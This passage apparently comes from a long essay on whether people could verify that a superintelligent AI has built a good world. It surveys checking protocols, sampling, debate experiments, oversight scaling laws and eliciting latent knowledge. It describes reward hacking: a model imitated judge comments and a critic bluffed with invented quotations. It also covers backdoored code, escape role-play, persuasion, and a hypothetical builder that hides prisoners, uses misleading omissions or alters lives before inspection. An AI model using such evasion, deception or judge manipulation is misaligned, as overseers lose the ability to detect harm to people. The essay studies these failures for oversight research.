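The second case needs only one outside judgment, however many the computation uses, but the judgments must follow a polynomial of low degree, meaning one with no high powers. The simplest example is a straight line, where the right answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 might be 5, 7 and 9, and so on. The builder has to commit to a line of its own. If that line differs from the true one, the two cross at most once, so the builder's answers are wrong almost everywhere, and one random question will almost certainly expose the error.

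In the full protocol, the builder commits to one polynomial for its questions and another for its answers. With a million questions and judgments of degree 10, a false polynomial for the answers can match the true one at no more than 10 million points. If the checker picks one of 2^128 points at random, the builder's chance of passing with a false answer is about 3 in 10^32, leaving aside the chance that it breaks the cryptography. Unlike sampling, this would catch a single false answer among a million.

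Nobody has shown that human judgment follows a low-degree polynomial. Even if it did, the checker would have to get a verdict at a point that may not correspond to any real question. Databases are more promising, because there is a standard way to extend one into a low-degree polynomial. A checker might then confirm that the builder had calculated correctly from the world's medical records. But someone she trusts would have to compute the polynomial's value at her random point. That value generally depends on every record, and the records could be false. Chen, Kalai and Xi have not tested their protocols in practice, and they leave open which real tasks are robust enough.

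### When the person makes mistakes

In those protocols, the human answer counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues instead let the person carry out the checks, and they allow for her mistakes.

Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. Even if every mistake lets the claim pass, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

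$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q).$$

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each time the claim passes a check, she divides the score by $\bar q$, so harder checks earn more. She accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that she is willing to take. She rejects if the claim fails a check or if she runs out of time. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\text{accept a false claim})\le\delta,\qquad \Pr(\text{accept a true claim})\ge\prod_{m=1}^{K}a_m c_m.$$

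The first guarantee holds whatever the AI does. If the claim is false, the score can't rise on average, because any gain from passing is at least balanced by the chance of falling to zero. Since the score starts at 1, its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%, so a threshold of 20 limits the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%. The second guarantee applies to an honest AI. *a_m* is the lowest chance that the AI answers adequately in round *m*, *c_m* is the lowest chance that the person then checks correctly, and *K* is the number of rounds that an error-free review needs.

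Longer reviews therefore reject more true claims. Suppose the person checks items at random, and at least 5% of the items are false if the claim is false. The table shows how many checks she needs, and how often a true claim passes all of them if she wrongly fails 1% or 0.1% of true items. It assumes she never passes a false item.

| Highest acceptable risk of accepting a false claim | Checks needed | True claim survives, 1% wrongly failed | True claim survives, 0.1% wrongly failed |
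|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 90 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| One in a million | 270 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

So a person who correctly judges 99% of good items would reject almost half of true claims at the weakest standard and 93% at the strictest.

Having a second visitor recheck reported faults makes a true claim much less likely to be rejected. Suppose visitors wrongly fail 1% of good items and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones. With one visitor per item, checking 66 items is enough to bring the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, but a true claim passes only 52% of the time. If a second visitor rechecks every item the first one fails, and either can pass it, they need to check 73 items, and a true claim passes 99% of the time. This assumes that the visitors make mistakes independently. A builder that knows how to make a bad item look good to one visitor can probably fool the other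 in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues require the person to be reliable after every possible conversation, including one where the AI presents accurate answers in a way that makes them hard to check. An average success rate from ordinary reviews wouldn't establish that level of reliability, and the researchers haven't measured how reliable people are.

One of their examples shows how narrow the range of workable reviews can be. A person with a calculating tool checks the product of two 20 × 20 matrices, and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong answer and a 10% chance of rejecting a right one. Under their assumptions about human effort and attention, five of Freivalds' checks meet both targets. Four leave too high a chance of accepting a wrong answer, and with six they can no longer guarantee that the chance of rejecting a right one stays within 10%. Multiplying the matrices directly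 misses the first target because the person makes too many mistakes. But if the direct check is only half as demanding as they assumed, it also meets both targets.

In another example, an organiser checks a conference schedule against 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. If she never made mistakes, checking all 100 once would be enough. If she instead draws one requirement at random each time and checks it correctly with probability 0.9, she needs 332 passed checks to bring the risk of missing a broken requirement below 5%. If she draws at random in only a fifth of her checks and uses the rest to follow up on whatever seems suspicious, she needs 1,663 in total. Her follow-up questions might well find a conflict sooner, but they don't count towards the guarantee, because the AI's answers may have led her to ask them.

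### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second AI took the human's place. One language model answered a hard multiple-choice question and defended its answer, while the other could accept, reject or challenge it. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's original answer.

| Answering model and checking model | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
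|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 57% | 3 of 8 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% |

On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right for the first two pairs. When Haiku accepted Sonnet's original answer, that answer was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the final answer in all other cases. Gemini gave too few wrong answers to tell. But on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may not have known enough to check difficult claims, and so challenged only the ones it partly understood.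 A person questioning a superintelligence could easily do the same.

They also told Sonnet to deliberately defend wrong answers on GPQA Diamond. Haiku accepted 12 of 198. When they also told Sonnet that its checker was a smaller model and that it should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could easily be chance. Haiku did fairly well, but these were only two ways of deceiving it. The simulations also don't test the two guarantees, because the checking models didn't make the random checks the theorems need or keep a running score.

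### Ten hours with each of 200,000 people

Suppose the thousand checkers spend ten hours on each life they examine. In their 2 million hours, they can examine the lives of 200,000 of the ten billion people.

This is plenty to estimate how common something is. If they choose people at random and can tell who is content, they can estimate the share of contented people to within about 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The accuracy depends on how many people they visit and hardly at all on the size of the population.

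It is much too few for finding something rare. If one person in a million is suffering terribly, there are 10,000 such people in the world, and the chance that the checkers miss every one of them is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{200{,}000}\approx e^{-0.2}\approx 0.82.$$

They would need to examine about 3 million lives, which would take fifteen years, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one person who is suffering terribly. If they examine 200,000 lives and find no such person, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 150,000 people are suffering terribly.

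Mistakes by the checkers make this worse. If a visitor recognises terrible suffering only half the time, the chance of missing every case rises to 0.90, and the checkers need to sample 6 million lives for the same 95% chance of finding one. False alarms are easier to deal with. If visitors wrongly report suffering in one life in a thousand, they will raise about 200 false alarms, and spending another ten hours on each would take one checker a year.

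The checkers could travel less by visiting 1,000 neighbourhoods and meeting 200 people in each. This would work reasonably well if the victims were spread evenly around the world. But if they all lived in a single neighbourhood out of the 970,299, the chance of finding them would fall from 18% to about 0.1%.

A million checkers would do better. They could examine 200 million lives, or 2% of the population, and would almost certainly find at least one of the 10,000 victims. But if there were only a hundred victims, they would have a 13% chance of missing all of them.

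### Who chooses the sample

All these figures assume that every person is equally likely to get a visit and that the visitor sees the life that person would have had without the visit, but the builder can make either assumption false.

To choose people at random, the checkers need a complete list of them. In the conference example, the organiser writes the list of requirements herself before the conversation starts, so the AI can't leave one out, but the checkers can't list ten billion people themselves. If the builder keeps the register and leaves out 10,000 prisoners, the checkers will find none of them, even if they visit everybody on the list.

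They could choose places instead of names. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so if they searched 200,000 random points, their chance of hitting a one-square-kilometre prison would be about 0.04%. They would also have to choose the points with their own dice, because a computer the builder made might produce numbers that looked random but the builder knew in advance.

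Fair dice hide the choice only until the checkers roll them. In Freivalds' check, the builder has already handed over *C* by then, and in the protocol for robust computations the fingerprint stops it from changing its list. But nothing stops the builder from changing a person's life after the roll. Before the checkers reach her, it could treat her illness, threaten her, or put somebody else in her house, and it would have to do this for only one person in 50,000. The checkers could try to leave it no time by rolling the dice in the street and going straight to the door the dice pick, but then the builder would only need to make sure they were in a street where people live well.

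## How well do these methods work in experiments?

The theorems about debate and questioning assume a judge who gets the small questions right, or gets them wrong at a known rate. Experimenters have tested these methods with real judges, both people and weaker AIs, by counting how often the judges reach the right answer.

In the usual design, the experimenter knows the answer to a question but the judge doesn't. Some judges hear a debate, while others hear from a single adviser, which is called *consultancy*. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that the adviser argues for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. A judge who always believes her adviser will therefore be right 50% of the time.

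### Arguing about a text the judge can't see

Many of the early trials used reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In 2022 trials, debates of one or two turns didn't help human judges. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Many errors under consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong AIs also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that judges did better still when debaters were optimised to be persuasive.

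The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tried debate on mathematics, code and logic problems, where nothing was hidden from the judge, and found smaller gains over consultancy. Debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So at least some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from the judge getting better at weighing arguments.

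Finding evidence would still be very useful to people who can visit only one life in 5,000. But the debaters in those trials argued about a fixed text, whereas a builder can change the world that the debate is about.

Consultancy is close to a person questioning a single builder, so its failures matter too. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2024 comparison in which judges agreed with advisers more often as the advisers became more capable. The advisers were wrong half the time, so the judges became less accurate.

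### People as judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a trial in which people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, in which they heard from one adviser. In consultancy, accuracy fell most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, among people who held mainstream beliefs and heard an argument against their initial view.

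In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each arguing for one of the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words.

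Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% right to 57.6%, which is still not much better than guessing. Judges who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. This is good evidence that debate helped, but chance may explain part of the improvement, because the debate group started ten points lower and would be expected to get about half right just by guessing again.

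More confident judges were more reliable. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debates with the trials in which people later discussed their answers, 61.3% of judgments made after reading a debate were right. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. Weighting each vote in a group by the judge's confidence also helped, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other people did not measurably improve accuracy.

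If each judge is right 57.6% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of about 115 judges will be right 95% of the time. But people who read the same debate tend to fall for the same misleading argument, so a thousand judges who read one debate about a world might be little more reliable than a few dozen.

Results for AI judges were mixed. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges' training data probably already included the relevant facts, so the debates gave them less new information.

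Deliberation could also lead panels of AI judges away from the right answer. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them deliberate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of the same model, outvoted judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, while outvoted judges with the false belief switched to it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Checkers who used AIs to help them judge would therefore have a reason to avoid using seven copies of the same model.

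### One good objection

An adviser who has to defend a wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline to compare debate against. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this handicap by having a strong AI, the proposer, solve a problem and argue for its own solution. In the debates, a second copy of the strong AI, the critic, could agree or disagree with the proposer. A weaker AI saw the whole problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule behind a pattern of grids.

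Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. For each verdict, the F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

For the verdict "correct", *TP* is the number of right solutions the judge approves, *FP* the number of wrong ones she approves, and *FN* the number of right ones she rejects. The judge who approves everything scores 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so hers is 0.41.

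The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy for each pair of models. The last two columns show how often the judge, when it gave a correct verdict, worked through the problem itself instead of just summarising what it had heard.

| Debater, judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
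| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate.

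They conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, because otherwise the judge gains nothing by listening to it. The judge also has to check the critic's claims, because even an excellent critic doesn't help if the judge only reports that the two AIs disagree. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the other two. With only five pairs, we can't tell how much each condition matters separately, or whether both just reflect how capable the models are.

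When debate helped, judges mainly improved by approving fewer wrong solutions. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right solutions as before. Approving a wrong solution is the more important error to reduce when people are deciding whether to accept a world. In the programming trials, a second adviser arguing independently for its own solution didn't have the same effect, so the benefit came from the criticism and not just from using more computation.

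These results also bear on Leike's claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In every pair, the debater was better at checking solutions than at finding them. The debaters solved between 60% and 74% of the problems on their own, but correctly judged between 76% and 91% of proposed solutions. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of checking, since random guessing gets half of yes-or-no verdicts right and almost never solves a programming problem. The debaters had the same advantage in the two pairs where debate achieved nothing, so the success of debate depended on whether the judge could use the debater's ability to check solutions.

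The rebuttals made no measurable difference. When Elasky and colleagues removed them and gave the judge only the solution and the critic's first response, the verdict stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases for the three pairs that benefited. A checker might therefore get most of the benefit from one good objection. But the rebuttals in these trials addressed the whole solution. The trials didn't test dividing a claim into smaller and smaller parts, as Alice and Bob do when they narrow a count of ten billion people down to one, so this approach might still help.

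A superintelligent critic would easily be better than a human judge at finding faults in a world. It is harder to ensure that the judge can check the critic's claims. She can check a claim that there is a prison at a named place, but usually not a forecast.

### Wider gaps in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that is trying to get past it. They described the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard has a rating of *G* in a game and the Houdini has a rating of *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

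$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}.$$

A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. Each model had one rating for playing the Guard and another for playing the Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different chatbots. This let them estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's.

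| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two AIs | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A debate judge who picks a side at random wins half the time, so a judge who wins 51.7% of the time has learned almost nothing. Debate's score is far higher than those of the other methods, but random players almost never win the other games. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better in the debate trials, and more capable debaters didn't make the judge do worse. This is what we would hope to see if two equally strong debaters cancel out each other's tricks.

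These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success. Adding steps makes the gap in ability at each step smaller, but every step has to succeed. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of seven succeeds less than half the time. Likewise, people who rely on an AI to run their world for centuries would have to oversee it successfully many times, and their chance of never failing falls exponentially with the number of times.

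Backdoor Code is the most like a hidden catastrophe of the four games, because the program still passes its ordinary tests. Stronger models were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked, but their backdoors were no harder to spot than the weaker models'. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and all the Houdinis misbehaved because someone had told them to. We therefore can't learn much about a superintelligence from the exact percentages, but for every game except debate, the estimates keep falling as the Houdini gets stronger.

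### Winning approval without being right

A judge's approval can become less informative as an AI learns to get it. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that training language models on human approval can make them produce convincing but wrong answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tracked this process with an AI judge. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker Gemini model approved its solution. They used the correct answers only to monitor the training.

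At first the model got better at mathematics. Then the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to write comments in its solutions as though it were the judge. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

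Kenton and colleagues then gave the model a second role as a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when they rewarded right answers directly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, which it hadn't done without a critic. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when a judge's approval has stopped being a sign that an answer is right, so a method that needs somebody to stop training at the right moment isn't much use.

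The critic also learned to fool the judge. In preliminary trials with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit each criticism to between 50 and 150 words, although they recognise that some real errors take longer to explain. When they weakened the judge, the critic bluffed, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate again, but the solver began using capital letters and making accusations. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts them. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues in 2026, the solver became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

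Training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth also proved hard. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this well. Another critic, trained to bring the judge to the right verdict, improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from it. An honest AI might know that a world is bad and still struggle to convince the people judging that world.

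People are also persuadable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Each persuader argued for a position on British policy in a text conversation with a member of the public, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's agreement 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, but it still shifted agreement 4.1 points more than they did.

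The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false. Such a limit might therefore protect human judges too, as it did the AI judge in the mathematics trials. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as very good human debaters, and a superintelligence might make better use of 50 words than they do.

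In another trial, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence, so the AI influenced what people did with their money as well as what they said in a survey.

The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months later. This suggests that, as a simple precaution, the checkers could wait several months after their last conversation with the builder before they vote. But they can't take this precaution if they have to decide on the day of the conversation.

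### Training an AI to be checkable

Developers can also train an AI to give answers that are easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained a strong model to write solutions that a small AI could evaluate more easily. People working under time pressure also found the resulting solutions easier to check, which is encouraging because the checker used in training was a small AI. But Elasky and colleagues point out that this kind of training is meant to make reasoning readable, not to make conclusions true.

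Making an answer look orderly isn't enough. Kenton and colleagues also tried having their model set out its mathematics in short numbered steps, without a critic. Its accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell quickly, perhaps because keeping to the format took effort away from the mathematics. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem with explanations. When an AI explained its verdicts on factual claims, people checked the claims faster but also accepted convincing wrong answers.

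Written criticism from an AI has done better. It helps people find more of the real faults in summaries and programs, although the AI sometimes reports faults that don't exist. Larger models are better critics, but they also produce work that is harder to criticise. If both trends continue, a stronger critic may be no better at finding the faults in a stronger AI's work.

The theory of debate recommends breaking an argument into small pieces, but a trial of this with people was unpromising. In 2020, William Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. Together the judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. This matters for any protocol that treats a human answer to a small question as correct, because a short question can still be hard to judge without its context.

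A stricter approach is to train a model to convince a fixed program instead of a person. In 2025, Noga Amit and colleagues trained what they call self-proving models, which answer a question and then prove the answer to a checking program through a series of exchanges. The program protects against false answers from any source. Training affects only how often the model can prove true answers, so it can't weaken the check as the Gemini model weakened its judge. But nobody has such a program for checking whether people are living well.

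Developers already use some of these ideas in ordinary training. Li and colleagues mention a large mathematics project from 2025 in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism. Mathematics suits this approach because people largely agree on what counts as a mistake.

### Experiments without an answer key

An experimenter needs to know the correct answers to score a judge. Researchers often get them by *sandwiching*, which means testing people who know less than the AI in some field and comparing their verdicts with those of experts who know more than the AI. This works for medicine or law today, but no human expert would know more than a superintelligent builder, so none could supply the answers.

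The gaps in ability in these trials are also small. In the mathematics experiment, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model it was judging could solve about 75%. The gap between people and Claude Opus 4.5 on an obscure scientific topic is wider, but a participant could probably have found the answer with an afternoon in a library, whereas nobody could look up whether ten billion people are flourishing.

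Short tasks make it easier to collect enough verdicts, but they leave out much of what would make a world hard to judge. Each debate in the trials by Carro and colleagues contained at most 600 words, in which Alice and Bob could barely describe how one town gets its water. Carro and colleagues also note that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so their results concern average cases, not the worst claims an adversary could choose. A builder that wanted to deceive people would choose the claims its judges were most likely to get wrong.

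Experimenters could get closer to the real problem by simulating a country, hiding a prison in it, and having two strong AIs argue before human judges about whether the prison exists. The experimenters would know the answer because they had built the country. They could then make the country larger or the debaters stronger, and measure how quickly the judges' accuracy fell. This would test whether people can find something terrible in a world when they agree on what counts as terrible.

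Neither the COVID-19 trial nor the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether people can tell that a world is good. The trial could count right and wrong verdicts because its questions were about facts. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about public policy, which is closer to judging a society, but they could measure only how far the AI changed people's views, not whether it changed them in the right direction.

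## Can an AI's summary of the world be trusted?

If the thousand checkers did nothing but read for a year, at 250 words a minute, they would read 30 billion words in total, or three words for each of the ten billion people. They will therefore learn most of what they know about the world from a summary, and only an AI could take in enough of the world to write one.

Choosing what people look at is also a kind of summary. Christiano told Davey that people needn't evaluate every decision a machine makes and can concentrate on those where feedback would most reduce uncertainty. His example was a phone that interrupts a call with a calendar alert, isn't sure whether it should have, and sends a record of the decision to a human evaluator. This works for decisions the machine is unsure about, but a builder that had no doubts about its sealed facility under the sea would never send it for review.

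### A report in which every sentence is true

A summary can fail by stating something false or by leaving out a fact that would have changed the verdict. Here is a report that leaves something out:

> Ten billion people live in this world. On average, they live to 112. Every neighbourhood has clean water, plenty of food and a clinic within ten minutes' walk. In last year's survey, 97% of residents said they were content. Visitors may enter any neighbourhood without notice and talk to anyone they meet.

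Every sentence in the summary is true, but ten thousand prisoners are suffering in the facility under the sea. The facility isn't in a neighbourhood, so the sentences about clinics and visitors don't cover it. The prisoners don't count as residents, so nobody surveyed them. The average lifespan does include them, but even if they all die at thirty, they lower it by only 43 minutes.

The survey's timing also makes its result misleading. It takes place in the week after a festival at which the builder gives everybody a drug that keeps them cheerful for two weeks. During the rest of the year, only half of them would say they were content.

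If the report had claimed that everyone in the world could leave home whenever they liked, one visit to the facility would have disproved it. But the actual report doesn't mention prisoners, so the checkers could confirm all five of its sentences and end up more confident than before.

The checkers can sometimes turn an omission into a falsehood by asking a direct question. If people are being held against their will and the checkers ask about it, the AI has to admit it, refuse to answer or lie. Direct questions are a good defence against anything the checkers think of. They would probably think to ask about prisons, but they might not think to ask what people had swallowed in the week before the survey.

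### Summaries of summaries

One way to summarise something too long to read is to summarise its parts, then summarise those summaries, and so on. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this, mostly with novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage. The model then combined those summaries in groups of ten to thirteen, and usually needed two more rounds to produce a single summary.

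People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two. They didn't have to read the books, because they compared each summary only with the text it summarized, which was either a passage or a set of shorter summaries. Using people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

To test the method, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries were clearly worse on average than human-written ones, but more than 5% of them scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Summaries of whole books got much lower ratings than summaries at any single level, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next.

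Some of the mistakes were false statements. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, which is clear from the rest of the chapter. The model was given only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A reader can trace an isolated claim like this through the summaries to the original text. With ten billion people and ten summaries combined at each level, tracing a claim from the top summary to a single life would take ten steps.

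When a summary omits something, there is no statement in it for a reader to trace back to the source. The model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with his winning the presidency and leaves out his childhood, his marriage and his time in the Senate, all of which the best human summary covers. Someone who hadn't read the book would have no reason to think anything was missing.

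Checking each level against the level below can still catch many omissions. The summaries of ten billion lives would number about 1.1 billion. If it takes an hour to compare one with the ten below it, the thousand checkers could check all 1.1 million summaries that cover ten thousand people or more. They would notice if one of these left out a prison mentioned in the summaries below it. But they would have time for fewer than one in a thousand of the rest. And if the records of individual lives never mention the prison, every summary could match the level below perfectly and the checkers would still miss it.

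Summaries can also lose information without anybody making a mistake. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which small details hint at growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, but together they form one of the book's main themes. Similarly, suppose that one person in a thousand moves away each year and never contacts anyone again. In a neighbourhood of 10,300 people, that is about ten people a year, which is hardly worth mentioning in a summary. Across the whole world, it is ten million. The summaries would miss them, though a census would find them if somebody had thought to count them.

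### A second AI that criticises the summary

Another AI can help people notice what a summary leaves out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. In one example, the summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the kingdom is in a video game.

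People given these critiques found about 50% more flaws. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in a summary that somebody had written to mislead.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could detect flawed summaries with how well it could explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up with detection as models grew, so even large models may detect flaws that they don't put into words. If an AI gave a report a 90% chance of containing a serious flaw but couldn't name it, checkers would have no specific flaw to investigate. They could reject every report that the AI rated as probably flawed, but they would lose some good worlds.

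Later work on computer code had similar results. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred an AI's critiques of naturally occurring mistakes to critiques written by humans 63% of the time. People who worked with the AI found about as many real bugs as the AI did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

The critics in these experiments could read the whole text or program. If a critic of the builder's report can read only the builder's records, it can find facts in those records that the report omits, but it can't detect anything about the world that is missing from the records.

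### What the AI knows and what a person would conclude

Asking a direct question helps only if the AI answers truthfully. Christiano and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center, call the problem of getting truthful answers *eliciting latent knowledge*. For the SmartVault, they imagine adding a *reporter* to the model that predicts the footage. The reporter reads the model's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

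People would train the reporter on cases they understand. They might let a weak AI run the vault, so they could easily tell what had happened, and reward the reporter for right answers. They would then hope its answers would stay truthful when a stronger AI did things they couldn't follow.

But two very different reporters could do equally well in training. A *direct translator* converts what the model knows into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

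| What happens | What the footage looks like | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it openly | An empty stand | No | No |
| A robber takes it and puts up a crude photograph | An obvious fake | No | No |
| A robber takes it after tampering perfectly | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters get them right. Only the fourth case distinguishes the reporters, and people would label it wrongly. Adding it to the training data would make things worse, because it would reward the human simulator for repeating their mistake. If people give the wrong label in a fraction *e* of the training cases, and each reporter does its job perfectly, their error rates in training are

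$$\text{human simulator: } 0,\qquad \text{direct translator: } e.$$

If every label is correct, *e* is zero and the data don't favour either reporter, but with even one wrong label in 10,000, the human simulator does better. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong. This would prevent many accidental errors from counting against the direct translator, but it wouldn't help when people are confidently mistaken.

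The same thing could happen with people instead of diamonds. To predict what a frightened woman will tell a visitor, a model may have to represent her fear. The checkers can test that prediction by sending a visitor. But if they ask the model whether she is frightened, they can't test its answer, so they can reward it only for an answer that seems plausible. Alignment researchers call a fact *inaccessible* if people can't check it and a model doesn't reveal it just by learning to predict things they can check. A human simulator could write a convincing summary of a world full of inaccessible facts, because it would report what its readers would have concluded themselves.

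### Two attempts to separate them

Christiano and colleagues proposed a series of training methods and looked for a case where each would fail. In one method, a person runs the vault and tries to fool other people. She knows what she did, so she labels the footage herself. Suppose she uses one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and an observer thinks of only three others. A reporter that imitates the observer will then give the wrong answer, while the direct translator will give the right one.

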